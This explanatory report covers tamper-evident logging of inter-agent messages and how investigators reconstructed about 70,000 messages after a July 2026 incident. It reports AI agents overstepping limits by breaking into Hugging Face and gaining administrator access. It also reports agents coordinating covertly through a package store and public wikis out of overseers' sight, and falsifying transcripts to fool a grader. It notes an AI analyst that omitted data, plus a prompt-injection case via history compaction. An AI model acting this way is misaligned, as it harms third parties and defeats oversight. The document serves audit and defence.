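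These detection rates follow almost directly from how hashes work, so the time, storage and fees required are more informative. Recording an action took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and the record grew from 272 to 512 bytes. At the fees assumed in the paper, publishing one hash for every 100 records would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

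Anything logged since the last published hash is unprotected. A company whose agents exchange a million messages a day would fill a batch of 1,000 in about 86 seconds. Publishing a hash for each batch would cost about $2.30 a day on the cheaper network.

A published hash also shows only that a record was created no later than the hash was published. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal without an evaluation, Brömme (2026) points out that the order in which hashes reach a blockchain may reflect fees and delays. The recorder has to number the messages to establish their order.

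### A Merkle tree for a million records

To check record 1 against the final hash of a simple chain, an auditor needs the text of every later record. This is slow with a million records and shows the auditor messages unrelated to the payment. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses such trees. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define two kinds of hash, one for records and one for pairs of hashes:

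record hash = H(0, record)

pair hash = H(1, left hash, right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. With a fourth record added to the payment log, the tree would be:

```
                 root
               /      \
             g          h
           /   \      /   \
          a     b    c     d
          |     |    |     |
records   1     2    3     4
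```

To prove that record 1 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the record and two hashes, b and h. The auditor hashes the record to get a, combines a with b to get g, and combines g with h to get the root. If the result matches the root that the operator published earlier, the record is in the log unchanged. The auditor never sees the other three records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record in a log of a million needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

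A similar proof, of at most 21 hashes for a million records, shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's records in the same order. An auditor who keeps only yesterday's root can therefore detect a deletion.

Certificate Transparency also gives each submitter a signed receipt. If A had such a receipt for its message and the log's operator couldn't prove that the message was in the log, A would have evidence against the operator. But a dishonest operator can show different people different versions of the log. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Auditors can reduce the need for trust by comparing the roots they received.

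### Missing messages and false entries

Neither structure reveals a message that never reached the log. If the gateway's software skips A's message, the next record follows the previous one and every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If S's software receives 22 but records 71, the chain will later prove only that nobody has changed the 71. Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and record a harmless substitute. Once an attacker takes over the machine that writes the log, only earlier entries remain trustworthy.

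A log of messages can also omit the event that explains an error. When an agent's history grows too long for its model, its software may shorten the history, a step called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, and compaction then drops one of the user's restrictions. The page's content ends up in memory, and a later session retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. The paper proposes a hash-chained record at each such transfer of information. The record for compaction would list which identifiers and restrictions the software kept or dropped, and include a hash of the full history.

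### Storage and recorders that agents can't control

Hashes can reveal that someone changed a record, but they can't restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original by blocking changes and deletions until a set period ends. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on such storage sufficient for audits within one company. The company still has to trust whoever administers the storage, and any personal data stored there by mistake will be hard to remove.

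The recorder should run on a separate machine under a separate account, and the agents should be able to add records but not edit or delete them. This helps guard against tampering such as the attempts by OpenAI's agents to falsify transcripts in July 2026, which the next section covers. An independent tap gives the company another record that the agents didn't write.

The ability to write records shouldn't give an agent any authority either. In Agent libOS, the runtime described earlier, Zhang separates records from permissions. If B falsely recorded that a manager had approved the payment, the entry wouldn't authorise B to pay. Zhang doesn't claim that these records are cryptographically protected, though, so the company also needs a copy that its database administrators can't access.

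### Comparing the sender's and receiver's logs

If A and S keep separate logs, an omission or a false entry in one of them will usually conflict with the other. Suppose A's log contains 950 messages to S, S's log contains 930 messages from A, and 890 appear in both. If the two logs miss messages independently of each other, the true number is roughly:

950 × 930 ÷ 890 ≈ 993

The two logs together contain 990 different messages (950 + 930 − 890), so about three are probably missing from both. The estimate doesn't cover deliberate concealment, because two agents that bypass the gateway to hide a message would both leave it out of their logs.

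If A recorded 22 and S recorded 71, the disagreement doesn't show which log is right. S can prevent this dispute by returning a signed hash of each message it receives. A then has evidence of what S received, and S can't later claim that the message contained 71.

An outside record of results can expose a gap in both logs. The bank's statement lists every payment, so the company can check that the logs contain the chain of messages that led to each one. Brömme also bases any check for missing events on an independent source for what the log should contain.

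### Hardware attestation

A receiver can use attestation to check which program recorded a message. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's other software can't read or change. If the gateway ran in one, S could check it as follows:

1. The gateway's developers publish its code and the hash of the finished program.
2. The processor hashes the program when it loads it.
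3. S sends a random number, and the processor signs that number together with the program's hash.
4. S verifies the signature and compares the hash with the published one.

If the hashes match and the published code logs every message before forwarding it, the operator can't secretly switch logging off. S must also reject messages that don't come through the gateway, since A could otherwise bypass it.

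Bindschaedler and colleagues present this as future work, so their measurements don't cover it. They note that stolen attestation keys and leaks from the protected area would remain risks. Attestation also can't ensure that the input is true. If A misreads the invoice, the gateway will record the wrong number exactly as A sent it.

| Technique | Changes after logging | Missing messages | False entries |
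|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with a hash saved elsewhere | Reveals them | Reveals only deletions after the hash was saved | No help |
| Write-once storage | Prevents them for a set period | Prevents only later deletions | No help |
| Recorder outside the agents' control | Prevents changes by the agents | Misses other routes | Prevents agents from inventing traffic records |
| Comparison of two logs | Reveals them if the logs differ | Reveals those that one side logged | Reveals a conflict, but not which log is wrong |
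| Attested gateway | No protection once the log is stored elsewhere | Prevents the operator from skipping messages on this route | Shows which program wrote the entry |

### Little reported protection in existing systems

Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance distinguishes traces that software only logs from traces that are tamper-evident or attested. The descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed do not mention tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. Those records are adequate for a developer debugging an agent, but an outside auditor has to trust the company that holds them.

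The survey can't establish how common such protection is in practice. Wang and colleagues began with 15 works and followed citations to reach 71, without a keyword search or a second independent coder. They assessed descriptions of the systems and didn't test them, so a product could have protection that its paper doesn't mention. Seventeen of the 71 works were unreviewed preprints, concentrated in areas that include monitoring.

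Tools for tamper-evident agent logs already exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype and also list AI Action Ledger, which uses hash chains, and ProofTrail, which provides Merkle proofs for tool-call receipts. An IETF draft also defines a hash-chained format for agents' audit records. The gap is probably that ordinary monitoring tools don't include this protection.

### Redacting personal data and trade secrets

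A message log can contain bank details, prices, passwords and customers' names. When a task crosses several companies, each may need the others' records to trace an error but be unwilling or legally unable to share all of its own.

Removing sensitive fields before storage gives the strongest protection, but it can remove the evidence. If the company replaced every account number with "[redacted]", A's message and S's summary would look the same in the log, and nobody could tell where 22 became 71.

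The company can instead replace each account number with a code that its software calculates from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that the code changed at S and may find the new code in the message about invoice 115. However, the codes hide similarities between numbers, so the investigator can't tell whether S swapped two digits or used an unrelated account.

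A record redacted after logging no longer matches its hash. The recorder can avoid this by hashing each field separately and then hashing the list of field hashes. The company can later redact the supplier's name and still prove that the account number is genuine.

Some logs leave out the model's reasoning as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it partly because it may contain private information or intellectual property, and because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. Leaving it out removes a possible clue to why S wrote 71.

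### Storing hashes in place of text

Companies can also exchange only hashes of messages and keep the text in their own storage, as Brömme recommends for agents' messages. If two companies later disagree about a message, each can produce its copy and check it against the shared hash.

A hash can reveal the contents of a predictable message. Someone who knows everything about A's message except the last two digits of the account number can hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matches. Even if the whole ten-digit number is unknown, a computer that tests a billion hashes a second could try all 10 billion possibilities in ten seconds.

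Adding a long random value to each message before hashing prevents such guessing. Both companies need the same random value to match their records, so A's software should send it with the message. The records may still expose other details. In Agent Flight Recorder, each record contains the tool's name and the time in readable form, which could reveal when a company makes payments.

Hashes support only exact matches, so an investigator can't search them for similar wording, a writing style or a watermark. If a company loses the original text, the hash still shows that a message existed, but the company can't use it to recover details such as an account number.

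### Releasing single records to an auditor

A company can encrypt its messages and give an auditor only the keys for those under investigation. Agent Flight Recorder derives the keys in two steps:

batch key = HKDF(master key, batch number)

message key = HKDF(batch key, message number)

HKDF derives new keys from an existing one and can't feasibly be reversed. To examine A's message, the auditor decrypts it with that message's key, hashes the text and compares the result with the logged hash. A Merkle proof then shows that the record belongs to the published log. The auditor can't use this key to read anything else.

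This protection depends on which key the company hands over. If a court orders it to disclose a batch key, the recipient can read every message in that batch. Deleting a single message key doesn't erase the message, because anyone with the batch key can derive the message key again. To erase the message, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies data protection law.

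The main drawback for attribution is that the company chooses what the auditor reads. It could release A's message with account 22 and S's summary with account 71 but withhold a notice that the supplier had changed banks. Every released record would be genuine, yet the auditor would wrongly conclude that S had made a mistake. S's lineage record lists the hashes of all 40 inputs, so the auditor can ask for each of them. The auditor still can't search the remaining messages for account 71 without more keys.

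If the companies agree on an auditor beforehand, they can use a timestamping service or a shared log, which Bindschaedler and colleagues say may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is more useful when the companies haven't agreed on an auditor, but they still have to decide who will keep the messages and release the keys.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

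Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after their release and oversee their operation. The 2026 amendment left this article unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

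These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amendment, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally does not have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's language model could count as such a change.

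Article 12 refers to "events" and doesn't mention messages between agents. A message inside a high-risk system would probably count as an event if it helped reveal a risk or explain how the system worked, for example if one agent sent another an applicant's credit score. But the Act sets minimum contents for logs only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

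A company's duty to keep logs covers only the logs under its control. If a high-risk system queries another company's agent, the system's logs may contain the question and the answer but nothing about how the other agent produced that answer.

The agents in the payment example probably fall outside these rules, because paying suppliers' invoices isn't among the uses listed in Annex III. Their operator still has to comply with data protection law, which the amended Act leaves in force. Even for a system within the rules, keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because a company that discovers a wrong payment at its annual audit could have lawfully deleted the messages it needed.

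## Reconstructing 70,000 agent messages after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store they downloaded software packages from. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

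Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how they linked the messages to the agents that wrote them. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine (26 June to 13 July), supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report.

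### Why the senders were hard to identify

Artifactory's accounts didn't distinguish one agent from another. In May and June, many agents used the same credential, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI removed that credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July, but agents still didn't have individual identities. They could still write to the store, and one noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone".

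The agents made up their own names, often from the name or number of their task, so agents with the same task tended to have similar names. The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841. Another agent with the same task later joined under a name that also began with PHASEONE. For a while, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project.

The agents confused the names too. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of the day at least 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of all messages. But nothing tied the keys to particular agents, and most of the attack was already over by then.

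OpenAI also had a transcript of each agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for the whole run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available.

The same agents also left messages outside the main board, in at least one other part of Artifactory's cache, in the fields that describe cached files, and in files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents sent through Artifactory. The investigators' impression was consistent with this estimate, but they didn't check it carefully.

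### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

An agent posted a message by creating a folder and using the message as the folder's name. The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a task that its author considered impossible:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Nearly all messages began with "zz", probably because the agents' usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put these names at the top.

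OpenAI copied this part of the store on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1,200,597 had names beginning with "zz". The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the rest and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. A folder's name has limited space, so an agent that wanted to share a file had to split it into hundreds or thousands of numbered pieces. The investigators put the files back together and sorted the remaining entries as follows:

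1. Software grouped entries whose names had the same beginning and a piece number.
2. It put the pieces of each group in order and joined their contents.
3. It tried to decode the result as a known type of file.
4. It sorted the other entries by their opening word, such as "ASK", "ANSWER" or "HOLD".

This recovered 4,489 complete files and found another 1,366 that were clearly damaged or incomplete. Together, these files accounted for 87% of the entries. The table shows the results for 7–13 July.

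| Kind of content | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 (from 972,978 entries) |
| Unsorted entries | 75,169 |

Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 messages, excluding files. The first three rows add up to 63,363, so this figure seems to leave out coordination messages and automated logs. Including those brings the total to about 70,300 messages, in addition to about 5,200 files. Most of the unsorted entries are probably pieces of files that the software failed to group, but a few thousand may be messages. AI agents wrote most of the sorting rules, and the investigators checked samples of the results but did not inspect every rule.

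### Dating the agents' actions

The store showed what agents had written, but the investigators needed the transcripts to identify which agent had written each message. OpenAI searched its transcripts from the July test for the address of the main board followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 agents, of which 1,074 ran on an internal research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with transcripts from an earlier selection, this gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

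To estimate when each action took place, they looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web response with a fresh timestamp. They then spread the steps between two such readings evenly:

estimated time = earlier reading + (later reading − earlier reading) × (steps since earlier reading ÷ steps between readings)

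Suppose an agent read the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 40 steps in between. The tenth step would get an estimated time of 10:05. If the first step was a download that took 15 minutes, the tenth step happened after 10:15, so the estimate is more than 10 minutes early.

The investigators tested the method by hiding one known reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 readings, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But clock readings tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the method had many nearby readings to use. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 10 of the actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. Ten cases are too few to rule out frequent larger errors.

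As with the gateway's log, times alone weren't enough to identify a message's author. The agents posted about 14,000 messages a day, so on average about four fell within 12 seconds of any action.

### Finding who wrote a message

The investigators had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that created each message they wanted to trace. Searching for the text alone wasn't enough, because it also appeared in the transcripts of agents that had read the message. Some agents also posted through scripts that ran in the background, so the author's transcript might contain the script but not the finished message. (In the payment example, a search for "account ending 71" would likewise find B, which read the number in the summary, as well as S, which wrote it there.)

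Once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, they could trace almost any message. They could also check the agents' names, and found that a given name usually referred to the same agent.

The transcripts could show whether one agent had copied an idea from another. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent created its own mailbox. In its reasoning, the agent described this as a new convention and a way around the crowded main list, so the investigators concluded that it had probably invented the mailbox independently. In the earliest clear case of copying they found, another agent later inspected an existing mailbox, noted the convention in its reasoning and created one too. An investigator who had only the folder names might have thought the idea spread from the first agent rather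 than the second.

To link messages on a larger scale, the investigators asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the most important messages that each agent had read or written in each section of its transcript. Matching the reads with the writes gave them a partial map of which agents had influenced which others. The map contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the board held, mainly because it included many that agents had tried and failed to post.

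In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to one coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The map shows only that an agent received an assignment and seemed to react to it. The investigators didn't rerun agents without the messages, and couldn't have for most of them, because OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model.

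### Testing the method on 100 messages

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 random messages from 7–13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search for the author of each. For 93 messages, it found the exact action that created the message. For another six, it found only the likely author. It couldn't trace the last one to any agent.

Some of the six messages were posted after the agent's transcript ended. Others came from activity that was lost when an agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, reverted to an earlier state. That agent later noticed messages it didn't remember writing. The published table of reasons lists seven messages, but the text gives six, perhaps because one message from a background script fits two reasons.

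If 99 of 100 sampled messages have an author in the transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the investigators' estimate of "well over 95%" is likely but not certain. For exact actions, 93 out of 100 gives an interval of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that container resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity is consistent with these results.

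The test covers only the main board. If that board held 95% of the messages in Artifactory, the 93% of its messages that the investigators could trace to an exact action would be about 88% of the total (0.95 × 0.93). The test also doesn't measure how often the AI agent named the wrong author, since nobody had a list of the correct authors.

The investigators' first set of transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the weaknesses that the agents exploited. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found the authors of six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and found the authors of 25%. Allowing for authors that its search had missed, OpenAI estimated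 that the first set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

The difference between three and six shows that a failed search doesn't always mean a transcript is missing. But the larger problem was how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Searching for signs of the attack missed most of the agents that wrote about it, while a simple search for the board's address found nearly all of them. An investigator who knows which channel the agents used should therefore start with every agent that used it, then look for suspicious behaviour.

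### Falsified transcripts and an AI analyst

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command wasn't the one that had run. The true number is probably higher, because the AI search that produced this count missed falsified entries by PHASEONE10841. The agents falsified entries to fool the program they thought would grade their work, but human investigators read the same transcripts. The falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but couldn't rule it out.

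The message board gave the investigators a second record to compare with the transcripts. If an agent falsified its transcript to hide a message, the message would still be on the board. But agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, so they may have been able to alter it first. The investigators saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. A hash of the board saved elsewhere each evening would have revealed any later change to the day's messages.

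GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis because people could not have read the transcripts in six days. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, and AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. OpenAI provided free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

The investigators describe this as a serious limitation. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An agent had once used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

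GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have caught it. A different company's model might have analyzed the messages better, or at least had less reason to be lenient. Claims about why agents acted as they did depend much more on the model's judgement than the simplest findings, such as the number of messages on the board.

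### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

Well before the attack, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents were communicating. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan for open ports in the research environment, a common way to look for machines to break into. Staff traced the scan to agents in the same kind of test and found them using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

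On the night of 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. Staff found an unauthorised user account and other changes that suggested an administrator-level takeover. They took the store offline, and OpenAI replaced it and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were posting messages in the new store.

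OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point or realise how significant the communication was, although their own staff had found the board eight days earlier. The problem was therefore more a failure to pass on what monitoring had revealed than a lack of monitoring. Responders to the July alert seem to have treated the takeover mainly as a server fault, which would explain why they didn't stop the messages, since an agent needed only the permissions for installing packages to post one.

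OpenAI adds that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This is OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess how it had handled the incident.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to examine an account on an outside service where agents had stored files. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory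 server and the same outside account. These matches linked the two investigations on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to cover training and tests of its most advanced models, and it aims to include every task in which a model can use tools. Its other changes mostly concern what happens after an alert:

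- The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.
- Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers for escalation, and a new protocol will specify who can decide to stop a test.

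Under these rules, the finding of 27 June should have led to a pause unless staff could show that it was harmless.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the board and the attack. Wijk and colleagues also looked for agents that tried to disguise their reasoning to fool the grading program and found no evidence of any. But OpenAI revised the monitor after learning what had happened, and it doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. That rate now matters more because each alert that staff can't quickly dismiss will interrupt research.

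### Posts on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, reported another large collection of messages between agents. The agents had posted them on DSEwiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone could edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives the total as 18,000 posts under 3,700 names the agents chose themselves. According to tbreak, the first successful post was on 24 May, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The agents appear to have been working on a test of web research, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

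The researchers had no transcripts, so they had to infer whose agents these were. Fortune (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". Much of the traffic in the server logs came through Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, and the researchers also found repeated visits linked to OpenAI employees.

None of this proves a link to OpenAI, since anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username and Azure has many other customers. The clues are more convincing together, because an impostor would have had to run thousands of accounts for weeks without any obvious benefit. The researchers treated the link as an educated guess, according to Ars Technica.

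An OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents were the company's, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't had a chance to review the findings before publication, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that they were.

Other people soon used the published posts to look for more. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing further sites within hours of the first news report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers had found at least 12 more by 9 September. The sites included a chemistry teacher's wiki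 from 2008 and a hobby site about text editors. Reuters got no reply from the owners of several such sites.

This is the similarity search described earlier, applied to the open web. It became less reliable once the researchers published the names and phrases, because anyone could then copy them. Posts older than the report are therefore better evidence than later ones.

Even with OpenAI's confirmation, outsiders know much less about the agents that posted on the wiki than Wijk and colleagues know about those in Artifactory. The 3,700 names could belong to fewer agents, if some used several names, or to more, if some shared one. Only OpenAI could find out how many agents there were, by searching its transcripts for the actions that created the posts.
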